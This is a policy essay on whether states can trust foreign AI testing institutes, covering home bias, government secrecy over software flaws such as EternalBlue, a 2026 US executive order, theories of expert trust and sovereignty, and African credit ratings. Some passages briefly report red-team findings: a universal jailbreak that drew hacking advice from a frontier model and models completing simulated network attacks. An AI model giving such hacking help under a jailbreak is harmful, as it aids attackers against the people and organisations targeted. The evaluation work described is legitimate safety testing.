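AISI has published many adverse findings about American models, including the biological weapons vulnerabilities in GPT-5. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network (Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden hacking advice for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

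American safeguards can be much stronger than DeepSeek's and still fail against a skilled attacker. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, the American models' 8% compliance rate came from a test with a common jailbreaking technique, and experts can do much better. AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, but it succeeded with both.

AISI needed the developers' help for some of this work. OpenAI gave it prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. An outside institute without such access might have found fewer problems and so made the American models look safer.

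Home bias could also affect tests of ability and tests of safeguards differently. A high hacking score is a warning about a model, but it is also a sign of technical leadership. A government that wants to show its industry is ahead therefore has some reason to report such scores in full, and CAISI's reports do present American models as better at hacking. A high safeguard score reflects well on the industry and suggests that the model is safe, so patriotism and leniency would both favour it. States that rely on CAISI therefore have more reason to want a second opinion on its safeguard results than on its hacking scores.

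## Would a government keep back what its AI tests find?

A skilful and unbiased evaluator can still leave other countries in danger if its government keeps the findings secret. Governments have long had to choose between disclosure and secrecy when they find software flaws. An intelligence agency that discovers an unknown flaw in a popular program can tell the maker, who then fixes it for every user, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. The United States, Britain and China all have rules for this decision, which suggest how governments might treat what they learn from testing AI.

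### How the US decides about software flaws

Officials call a procedure for making this choice an equities process because it weighs the competing interests, or equities, of different agencies. The White House published the charter of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on its review board: Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA, the budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the board's secretariat.

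1. An agency that finds a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and to agree or object.
3. Agencies that disagree have seven business days to settle the matter. If they fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
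4. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

The charter creates a presumption in favour of disclosing a flaw, "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Officials consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying or police work. They also consider relations with industry, and what would happen to relations with other countries if those countries learned that Washington had known about the flaw. Harm to foreign users counts only indirectly, through the question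 of how widely people use the product.

The board can also issue advice on protecting against a flaw without revealing it, or tell allied governments about it in secret. A close ally may therefore learn of a flaw when other states do not.

The presumption of disclosure does not cover every flaw, because an agreement with a company or a foreign partner may forbid the government to disclose what it learned from them. If an agency buys a hacking tool from a firm that insists on secrecy, the flaw the tool exploits can stay hidden even if the board would prefer to disclose it.

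### How much the US discloses

The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure left out products that were neither made nor used in the United States. The other 9% included both flaws the NSA kept secret and flaws that makers fixed before it told them. The NSA did not say when it disclosed the flaws, as Reuters pointed out at the time, so it could have used them for years first.

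The first annual count came out much later. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years and kept until then. The report did not include the number of flaws the government was still keeping. If the old 91% disclosure rate still applied, 39 disclosures would imply about four flaws kept, but nobody outside the government can check that.

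Neither figure measures severity. An agency could disclose a hundred minor flaws and keep one that opens most of the world's office computers.

### EternalBlue

The NSA kept back a flaw of that kind. Its tool EternalBlue exploited a weakness in the way Windows computers share files. According to former officials quoted in the Washington Post in 2017, the agency used the tool for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

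On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the National Audit Office. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June another attack, NotPetya, used the same tool and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

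The episode supports most of the withholding objection. The home state found a dangerous flaw, gained from it, and kept it secret from both its enemies and its allies, including the allies' hospitals. But the objection also depends on the assumption that other states would have protected themselves if they had known, and the evidence for that is mixed. The fix had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, and the health service's IT body had told hospitals in March and April to install it. A warning several years earlier would have given them more time, though some would probably still have ignored it.

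A government that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find or steal it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data in *Taking Stock* (2017) and put the rate at 15 to 20%.

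Suppose a flaw would do $10 billion of damage if criminals found it, a fifth of that damage would fall on the home state, and a year of spying with the flaw is worth $200 million. If criminals have a 5.7% chance of finding it that year, the home state's expected loss is $114 million, so it gains by keeping the flaw secret, while the rest of the world expects to lose $456 million. If the chance is 15%, the home state's expected loss rises to $300 million and it would do better to disclose. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore keep some flaws secret even when the expected damage worldwide exceeds the value of the spying, and even if it follows its procedure honestly.

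### Britain and China

Britain published its process in November 2018. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, runs the process, which also starts from the position that disclosure is best. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw, and a board takes the cases the panel cannot settle. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that oversees both. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides outside oversight.

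GCHQ does not review a flaw itself if a foreign partner has already put it through a similar review and then shared it with Britain. If the NSA decides to keep a flaw secret and tells GCHQ about it, no British panel reconsiders that decision. This exception matters to states that hope Britain will tell them about flaws the US withholds.

Under a rule in force since September 2021, China's government collects flaws that other people find. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, and may not give them to foreigners other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that bodies linked to China's main intelligence service had access to reports made under the rule. The ministry suspended a partnership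 with Alibaba's cloud division for six months after an engineer there found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told its American maintainers first.

The Chinese rule tells the state about flaws before anyone has fixed them, while the US and British processes decide what to do with flaws the state already knows about. Both Western governments promise more openness than China, but foreign readers have to take much of it on trust.

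### What the June 2026 order makes secret

Under EO 14409, the executive order of 2 June 2026, the tests of hacking ability are secret, and so is the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not cover biological or chemical tests. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

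It is less clear who decides what to share. The White House order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase might refer only to deciding which models are covered. In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, takes it to include decisions about sharing as well. On that reading, the head of a spy agency alone decides what others learn, without the ten-member board that would consider a software flaw.

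The order treats ordinary software flaws more openly. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to find flaws with industry and get fixes distributed. Foreign users of the same software benefit when its maker issues the fix. But the order does not mention the equities process or specify what happens to a flaw that an agency would rather keep secret.

A government might also keep a finding secret because the developer wants it to, even if no intelligence agency is involved. The order promises developers confidentiality and nondisclosure terms when they hand over a model, much like the agreements that can block disclosure of a software flaw.

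The order lets the government help developers choose "trusted partners" for early access. It does not bar foreign banks or ministries, but the government has published no criteria for selecting partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write some. It also wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's standards. These centres take no money from the developers, so they could catch honest mistakes and resist commercial pressure. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would do less to reassure a foreign government that suspects the department of withholding findings.

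Americans have struggled to learn much about the framework too. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy over the framework's secrecy in early September. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, but *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. If an American organisation with a legal right to request records cannot get them, a foreign ministry is unlikely to get them by asking.

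### What the US centre stopped publishing

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction reportedly reflected fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing privately. In May the Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

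CAISI soon resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain followed on 23 July. NIST also lists a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and an item on GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August. The draft on uplift studies appeared on 24 November. The Associated Press claim, carried by ABC News on 8 November, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too sweeping.

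The centre had published few reports on American models before the June instruction, so the record does not clearly show that the government silenced only those reports. The most recent evaluations on NIST's list that focus on an American model are the joint tests with Britain from 2024. The instruction may have stopped reports that the centre was about to release, but no public document shows whether any existed.

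The centre did stop publishing one kind of finding about Chinese models, its results on propaganda and censorship. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about the change. The GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, as it covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards but has no section on political content. A government worried about Chinese influence has lost information that the centre used to provide, and protecting American developers cannot be the reason.

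For a state that relies on foreign evaluators, the missing reports on American models matter more. A clean result is some evidence that a model is safe. But if an evaluator publishes nothing about American models, whatever it finds, a ministry would be wrong to take the lack of an American warning as any evidence of safety.

### Congress asks why

Members of both parties objected, mostly out of concern for American interests. Budd wrote on 26 June to ask that the centre's research be published "to the extent possible", arguing that it helps American developers and steers businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. On 25 June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

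In early August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reported. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requests an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and calls for a public framework set out in law.

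In *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, Khanna (2026) asked for the "specific justifications" for blocking the centre's model reports and requested an answer by 1 September. The Associated Press story in November mentioned questions from Congress but no answer to them.

These letters put some pressure on the administration, but not on behalf of foreign states. A reply in a classified annex would satisfy a senator, but a Kenyan or Chilean ministry would learn nothing from it.

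### What should the institutes share with partners?

Some secrecy is better justified. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a test for what the British and American institutes should give to the international network of institutes. Officials would share information if leaking it could not advance AI capabilities or harm national security, and if it contains no sensitive or proprietary company material. Otherwise they would keep it from the network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases individually.

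| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share |
| "Gray Area" | Results of pre-release tests once the model is out, results of later tests, risk forecasts, detailed test methods | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model parameters | Do not share with the whole network |

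Thurnherr gives two main reasons for holding results back before release. Developers fear that commercial rivals will learn what is coming, and a developer that stops trusting an institute may stop giving it information, which it usually has no legal duty to provide. Competing states could also use a leaked result, since they can learn which line of research is promising even from a bare score. A leak becomes more likely as more institutes receive the result.

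Sharing also makes the institutes more credible, helps their partners do useful research and can spare companies from conflicting demands in different countries. But Thurnherr also warns that sharing too much could leave every institute using the same methods and missing the same problems. A relying state therefore has a reason to want results from several testers, even if one of them shares freely.

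The scheme starts from what benefits Britain and the United States, and it puts the earliest warnings in a tier that most partners would not receive. The delay may do other countries little harm if a model stays inside a company, but it does more if the model is about to be released to the public, because attackers may get it on the same day that a foreign government first reads the results. With early access under the June order, US agencies could start fixing their systems a month or more before everyone else.

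The US centre has shared much of the top tier, including guides and definitions, but very little from the middle tier about American models. Britain has shared more. In spring 2026 AISI published hacking results for two American models. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%. In one case GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to do work that AISI estimated would take a human expert 12 hours. The American companies kept working with AISI afterwards, which suggests that publishing results after release need not destroy their trust.

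### Warnings without details

A government can also disclose a danger but withhold the details. The Record reported in December 2026, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that US officials had urged a faster switch to newer encryption methods because of unpublished discoveries about those now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from the results on quantum-resistant encryption that Anthropic had published that week. Cryptographers anywhere could examine Anthropic's papers, but not the discoveries behind the official warning.

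This resembles the middle option in the US equities process, in which officials issue protective advice without revealing the flaw. There is a good argument for withholding the method, since replacing encryption takes years and publication could help attackers in the meantime. The warning is also some evidence of good faith, because a government that only wanted to exploit the weakness would have kept quiet.

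But a ministry that receives such a warning cannot tell which of its systems to replace first, or whether someone can already read messages it sent last year. It has to decide how much to spend based on what another government tells it.

Foreigners learned even less from the order that shut off Anthropic's models in June. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins interviewed a Wall Street Journal reporter who traced the order to researchers at Amazon. Amazon's chief executive had taken their findings about Fable 5's safeguards to the White House. Many security experts who had seen the researchers' report thought the government had overreacted. Foreign customers got few details and no advice on whether rival models were any safer.

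### How AI findings differ from software flaws

The comparison with software works best for weaknesses in a closed model's safeguards. If testers tell the developer about a jailbreak, the developer can change the model or its filters for every customer at once. Those customers include the home state's own citizens, so the state has a strong reason to report the problem. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) notes that reporting software flaws began as voluntary cooperation and gained force only when buyers, insurers and auditors started to expect it. AI testing could develop the same way.

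No such fix exists for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The main remedy is a warning, and the home state of a rival developer has a strong reason to give one. Britain and the United States published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before the planned release of its weights. They reported that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Defenders everywhere could use these results, which also made a Chinese competitor look both dangerous and technically behind.

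Disclosing EternalBlue would have taken a spying tool away from the NSA, because the flaw could then be patched. Announcing what a closed American model can do does not remove the ability, and the NSA could go on using a powerful hacking model after every government had read its scores. In this respect, a home state has less to lose by sharing an AI finding than by disclosing a software flaw. It may still worry that high scores will encourage thieves to steal the model or show rivals what is possible, but AISI's reports suggest that general results can be published without obvious harm.

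The methods used to draw out a model's abilities are more sensitive. A prompt or set of tools that turns an average hacking model into an excellent one is useful to both spies and criminals. The evaluator's home state has reason to keep it secret, and few states that rely on its tests could object in principle, as long as they learned roughly how well the method worked.

A government would be most tempted to keep back the flaws that an AI model finds in other people's software. These are ordinary software flaws, so agencies that find them ought to put them through the equities process. But once many people have a capable model, a secret flaw will not stay secret for long. In the earlier illustration, if the chance that outsiders find the flaw within a year rose to 50%, the home state's expected loss would be $1 billion, five times what the flaw was worth to it. Disclosing the flaw would then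 serve the state's own interests as well as those of others.

While only the home state has the model, however, it has more reason to keep flaws secret, because it can find many quickly and expect few others to find them. In the illustration, if the chance of rediscovery during those weeks is 1%, the state's expected loss from keeping the flaw is only $20 million. A government with early access may repair its own systems first and tell others later, or keep the most useful flaws secret until rival models catch up. Other states would find this hard to notice, because they may not yet know that the model exists.

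## Is depending on foreign experts a loss of sovereignty in itself?

Suppose a foreign institute tests AI models thoroughly, reports everything it finds and favours nobody. A state that relies on it will have accurate beliefs about the models, but will be taking another government's word for them. Some critics think the state still loses part of its sovereignty. Whether they are right depends on whether it is reasonable to believe what one cannot check, and on what sovereignty consists of.

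### Taking an expert's word

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can have good reason to believe something without having any evidence for it. He held that a layperson's belief in a claim is rational if an expert has evidence for the claim and the layperson has good reason to think that the expert has done the necessary research. This holds even if the layperson could not do the research, judge its quality or understand the expert's reasons.

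The layperson has evidence about the expert, which adds nothing to the case for the expert's claim. A chain of people citing one another also has to end with someone who has seen the evidence for that claim. If a Chilean ministry believes a model is safe because Canada says so, and Canada says so because Britain does, the ministry's belief is no better founded than Britain's tests.

People can choose where to think independently, but nobody has time to do it about everything. Hardwig calls Kant's advice to think for oneself a "romantic ideal" that would leave anyone who followed it on every subject with crude and unreliable beliefs. Even scientists rely on one another. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. One author told him that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment.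 Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

By this argument, a ministry with no testers is reasonable to believe AISI, and would do worse to prefer the result of a crude test run by three of its own officials. But Hardwig says laypeople may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Fellow experts worry less about this because they can catch a biased colleague by checking the work. A state without testers therefore has more reason than Britain or the United States to ask who pays an evaluator and who appoints its head.

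### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects that Hardwig makes trust in experts sound blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between rival experts, and a small state has some of each: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and their track records.

The experts' arguments will be the hardest thing for a novice to judge, because the novice cannot tell whether many of their statements are true. Goldman suggests watching how the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, though a polished debater can give a false impression. This test works only if both sides argue in public, and in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, officials did not publish their evidence.

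Agreement between experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose institutes X and Y both report that a model is safe. Once a state has taken X's report into account, Y's report should change the odds that the model is safe by a factor of

P(Y reports safe | X reports safe, model is safe) / P(Y reports safe | X reports safe, model is dangerous)

If Y simply repeats whatever X reports, both probabilities are 1 and Y's report adds nothing. In the earlier example of an evaluator that catches 80% of dangerous models and reports them all, a clean result lowered the chance of danger from 50% to about 17%. If X is that evaluator, a clean result from a fully independent Y of the same quality would lower it further, to about 4%. If Y catches only half of the dangerous models that X misses, the chance would fall to about 9%. The British and American institutes probably fall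 somewhere in this range, because they run separate tests but work together and share software.

Appraisals are easier to get, because a government can ask its own computer scientists about a published method, and they don't need access to a frontier model to assess it. Formal credentials are less helpful in a field this young. Goldman points out that credentials partly reflect agreement, since the people who award them pass candidates who have mastered the methods those people favour.

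A small state can more easily learn about evaluators' interests, because their budgets and mandates are often public. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Evidence about funding is less useful when a whole field has the same bias. AI evaluators in every country could share a bias, since most need developers' cooperation to test closed models.

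Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. AI evaluators make few predictions that are so easy to check. A model that an institute wrongly cleared may do no visible harm for years, and if a developer fixes a flaw after a warning, outsiders may never learn how serious it was. A state can more easily check an institute's results on open-weight models, because a university can repeat the tests. It might then trust the same institute on closed models, but an institute that expected these checks would have reason to be careful only with the models that others could test.

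### What sovereignty can mean

A state can have the legal authority to decide about AI, practical control over the systems it uses, or the competence to judge them, and having one does not guarantee the others. Tran (2026) distinguishes these in *Who Can Change Course?* and notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. A ministry might have the legal right to ban a model and the technical means to block it, but lack the expertise to judge whether it should.

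Much of the debate is about the first two senses. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) identifies four ways states have used the word "sovereignty". One of them, domestic sovereignty, combines public authority with effective control. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) mostly means practical control, since it defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests. South Korea's lead strategist sets a stricter standard, that no critical part of the system should depend on a foreign company or government. Chatham House also describes a worry about legal authority, which is that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities make US companies hand over data they store abroad.

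*Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and adds up a country's scores for data, computing power, models and norms. The total also mainly measures control. A country with plenty of data centres could score well even if nobody in its government can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Tran similarly objects that single scores can hide the difference between having technical resources and being accountable for their use.

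*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to competence. It defines sovereignty as agency and choice, and recommends that governments invest in the people and institutions needed to evaluate AI systems. It also warns about companies that sell "sovereignty as a service", such as local data centres that look independent but deepen a country's dependence. The same could happen with testing. A national institute that ran a foreign partner's tests on the partner's servers would look sovereign even if its staff could not explain the results.

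*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure and its use, which requires both control and judgement. The paper contrasts China's emphasis on the authority of the state with a broader European idea of choice for society as a whole. It concludes that almost no country can control everything AI needs, from minerals to talent, and recommends alliances and a range of suppliers. Brookings and CEPS, the think tanks behind the paper, take donations from Google and Microsoft, which benefit when governments decide against building their own systems. The think tanks say the donations did not influence the findings. Chatham House also concludes that not even the superpowers can be fully self-sufficient.

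That conclusion is about building AI, but testing it is much cheaper. AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, while the planned investment in Stargate, an American data-centre project, is $500 billion. A country that could never afford to build a frontier model might still afford the staff to evaluate one, although money alone would not get them access to it.

### The argument premise by premise

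When a state relies on a foreign evaluator, the kind of sovereignty it most clearly lacks is the competence to judge.

1. A state's AI policy turns on facts about what models can do.
2. A state without testers cannot check those facts.
3. Whoever supplies the facts also shapes which questions get asked.
4. A state whose policy turns on answers it cannot check, to questions that someone else chose, does not fully govern itself.
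5. So a state that relies on a foreign evaluator does not fully govern itself, however honest the evaluator is.

A critic of the first premise can reply that much of AI policy depends on values and local conditions. Two governments might accept the same score for a model's hacking ability, yet one might ban the model while the other allowed it because its hospitals had better defences. Some rules, such as requiring a human to approve every change to the power grid, need no test results. But a government deciding how urgently to patch its systems after a new model comes out needs to know what the model can do. The argument still matters because the premise is true of some important decisions.

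The second premise is too strong. Officials can try the public version of a model, pay a university to test an open-weight one, and use Goldman's kinds of evidence to judge the testers. But they cannot repeat a test of a closed model with its safeguards off, or read classified results. The premise holds only for this narrower set of facts, though these include some of the most alarming ones.

Goldman's work supports the third premise. If a field excludes people with certain points of view, it may never gather the evidence they would have looked for. An institute in London or Washington might never ask whether a model's safeguards work in Quechua. But Peruvian officials need no technical expertise to notice that nobody has asked, and they could have a local university find out. Almost any government would also choose many of the questions that institutes do ask, such as whether a model helps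 people make biological weapons.

The best objection to the fourth premise is that every state depends on experts it cannot check, so if such dependence were enough to end self-government, no state would govern itself. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that public decision-makers cannot avoid relying on experts, who also rely on one another. An American president cannot personally check the NSA's tests any more than a Kenyan president can. The United States also worries about depending on its own AI suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that a US memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems, and the paper recommends the same to dependent states.

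This objection defeats the fourth premise but suggests a better one, that a lack of power over experts threatens self-government more than a lack of expertise does. An American president who doubts an NSA result can order a second test or replace the agency's director, and Congress can cut the agency's budget. A Kenyan president can do none of these things. Willard adds that even reasonable deference to authority tends to close off debate. A minister who knows only a foreign institute's conclusion cannot explain it to parliament, and the opposition cannot easily argue with it.

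### When dependence becomes domination

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies the idea of domination to relations between countries. Domination is an unchecked power to interfere in others' choices, whether or not anyone uses it. A benevolent despot may treat people well, but only for as long as he chooses to. Pettit also counts deception as interference. So an evaluator's government might dominate another state without having any say over that state's laws, if it could mislead the state about its options whenever it liked.

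Pettit thinks it is bad for one state to dominate another because citizens lose control of their own government when outsiders can push it around, not because domination is bad in itself. He therefore applies this objection only to states that represent their people. *The Domination of States* (2016) rejects that limit. The disagreement matters when an authoritarian government complains about foreign evaluators while silencing its own scientists.

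*Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that the ability to interfere is too broad a test of domination. Almost any stranger could rob a passer-by, and almost any foreign laboratory could publish a false report, but it would be odd to call all of them dominators. *The Domination of States* narrows the test by treating domination as a continuing relationship. A ministry is in such a relationship with an institute if it has to go back there for every new model, but not if it just happens to read one of the institute's reports.

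### Three invented states

Three hypothetical states must each decide whether to let their hospitals use a new American model. Each receives accurate test results, and nobody misleads them.

Arvia gets reports from institutes in London, Singapore and Beijing, and its own university tests open-weight models. It depends on foreigners for most of what it knows. But if one institute misled it, the others' reports might well expose the problem, and Arvia could stop using that institute without losing much. Its dependence is mostly harmless if the sources are partly independent. If the London and Singapore institutes repeated an American result, Arvia would have fewer independent sources than it thought.

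Brenland has only one source, but an agreement allows it to read the full test records, request tests in its own language and take disputes to a joint panel. The evaluator's government could still try to mislead it, but would run some risk of being caught. Tran's review suggests two further questions. The first is whether evidence of a mistake would reach someone with the power to correct it, which the panel has if its decisions are binding. The second is whether Brenland still has a workable alternative. If it doesn't, and the other government can cancel the agreement at any time, Brenland's officials may hesitate to use their rights. Brenland also needs a few people who can understand the records.

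Corsova receives a one-page summary from its only source and has no right to ask questions. The summary is accurate, but the evaluator's government could distort or delay the next one, or stop sending them, and Corsova could do little about it. Under Pettit's test for relations between states, their representatives must be able to talk straight to one another, without anyone having to sound like a "supplicant". Corsova fails that test if its trade minister softens a complaint about tariffs for fear of losing the summaries. It has then given up some self-government, even though every summary it received was accurate. Britain faced a milder version of this problem in September 2026, when it needed American permission to test new American models while preparing to call for tougher rules on AI.

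A real state can resemble Arvia on one question and Corsova on another. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, universities and institutes in many countries can test it, and a small state can compare their results. For an unreleased American model, the same state may have only one source of test results, or none.

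## What do African states' complaints about credit ratings show?

African governments have long depended on foreign evaluators to rate how likely they are to repay their debts, and these ratings affect the interest they pay. Three American firms, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business, and many African leaders think their ratings are biased. Agencies in other countries rate the same governments, so researchers can check for national bias.

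### How a government gets a grade

A sovereign credit rating is an opinion on how able and willing a government is to repay its debts in full and on time. Grades run from AAA down to D, for default, in steps called notches. Investors treat BBB- and above as investment grade and anything lower as junk. According to the African Legal Support Facility (ALSF), agencies score a country on factors such as growth, public finances and external accounts, weight the scores, and then apply their analysts' judgement. A committee makes the final decision.

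There are about 150 credit rating agencies, but most rate only companies in their own region. The three American firms' ratings influence more than 95% of the world's debt, according to Megatrends Afrika's *Judging One's Own Credit* (2026).

Laws and lending rules helped make the three agencies hard to avoid. Fuchs and Gehring, in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, describe an American rule that let money market funds buy only securities to which two officially recognised agencies had given one of the top two grades. Banks in the EU and the US could use only recognised agencies' ratings when calculating how much capital to hold. Many investment funds' charters also forbid them to buy junk bonds. A government's rating tends to limit the ratings of its country's companies too. In late 2025, S&P upgraded eight South African banks only after upgrading South Africa.

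### The complaint and the replies

Hangala reports that the African Peer Review Mechanism, an African Union body that monitors ratings, accuses rating agencies of refusing to base analysts in the countries they rate. It also argues that their methods leave too much room for subjective judgement and that their ratings are harsher than African economies deserve.

Some of the examples in *Africa Sovereign Credit Rating Review* (Nkhalamba, Mutize and colleagues, 2026) are weak. The review objects that S&P and Moody's downgraded Senegal in the second half of 2025 even though the country had raised $5.3 billion from regional investors. But it also says that audits had uncovered government debt that Senegal had not disclosed, which would worry any lender. It reports that nine African countries received upgrades in those six months and four received downgrades.

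The agencies say they apply the same criteria everywhere. Bloomberg's *S&P rejects Africa ratings bias claims* (2025) reports that S&P's head of sovereign ratings said the agency's method has been public for decades. In Reuters' *How Africa's 'ticket' to prosperity fuelled a debt bomb*, a senior Fitch analyst said African leaders wrongly assume all regions carry similar risks. Reuters asked officials from four African countries for evidence of bias, and none provided any.

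Moody's offered a statistical defence. If it were too harsh on African governments, they should default less often than other governments with the same rating. Moody's studied 40 years of defaults and found "perfect alignment" between African governments and others, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Can an African Credit Rating Agency overcome investor scepticism?*

This is a sensible test, but defaults are so rare that it can miss a modest bias. Suppose governments with a certain rating have a 3% chance of defaulting each year, and 20 African countries hold that rating for ten years. If the rating were accurate, we would expect six defaults. If the African countries were safer, with a 2% chance, we would expect four, but there would still be about a 21% chance of six or more. A harsh rating can also help cause a default by raising a government's interest payments until it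 cannot afford them.

### The $74.5 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of what the problem costs comes from Assa and Gevorkyan's *Reducing the Cost of Finance for Africa* (2023), a report for the UN Development Programme (UNDP). They first compared the three agencies' ratings with scores from Trading Economics, a data company whose algorithm uses economic data without analysts' opinions. They then used data from many countries to estimate how interest rates and government debt vary with ratings. Finally, they calculated what each African country in their sample would gain from a one-notch upgrade.

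Botswana, for example, was paying 7% on its bonds with a BBB+ rating from S&P. Assa and Gevorkyan estimated that an A- would reduce this to 6.2%, save $72 million in interest over the life of the bonds and let Botswana borrow another $103 million. Adding up the results for all the countries gives the total:

| Bonds | Interest saved | Extra borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| In local currency, 13 countries | $14.2 billion | $30.9 billion |
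| In dollars or euros, 16 countries | $13.8 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Total | $28.1 billion | $46.4 billion |

The calculation gives every country a one-notch upgrade, whether or not the agencies had underrated it. It therefore estimates the value of a better rating without showing that the countries deserved one. Governments would also have to repay the extra borrowing, which makes up 62% of the total.

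The interest savings are spread over many years. Dividing each country's savings by the average life of its bonds gives a total of roughly $3 billion a year. But Assa and Gevorkyan compare their $74.5 billion with a single year's aid to Africa.

Better ratings might not save even that much, because investors can see a country's problems for themselves. Assa and Gevorkyan cite research that found rating changes had little effect on the interest rates of new African bonds in foreign currencies, because markets mostly expected the changes. Another study they cite found that African governments paid interest rates 2.9 percentage points higher than expected from their economies and ratings. If these findings are right, much of the penalty comes from investors and would remain even if the ratings were fair.

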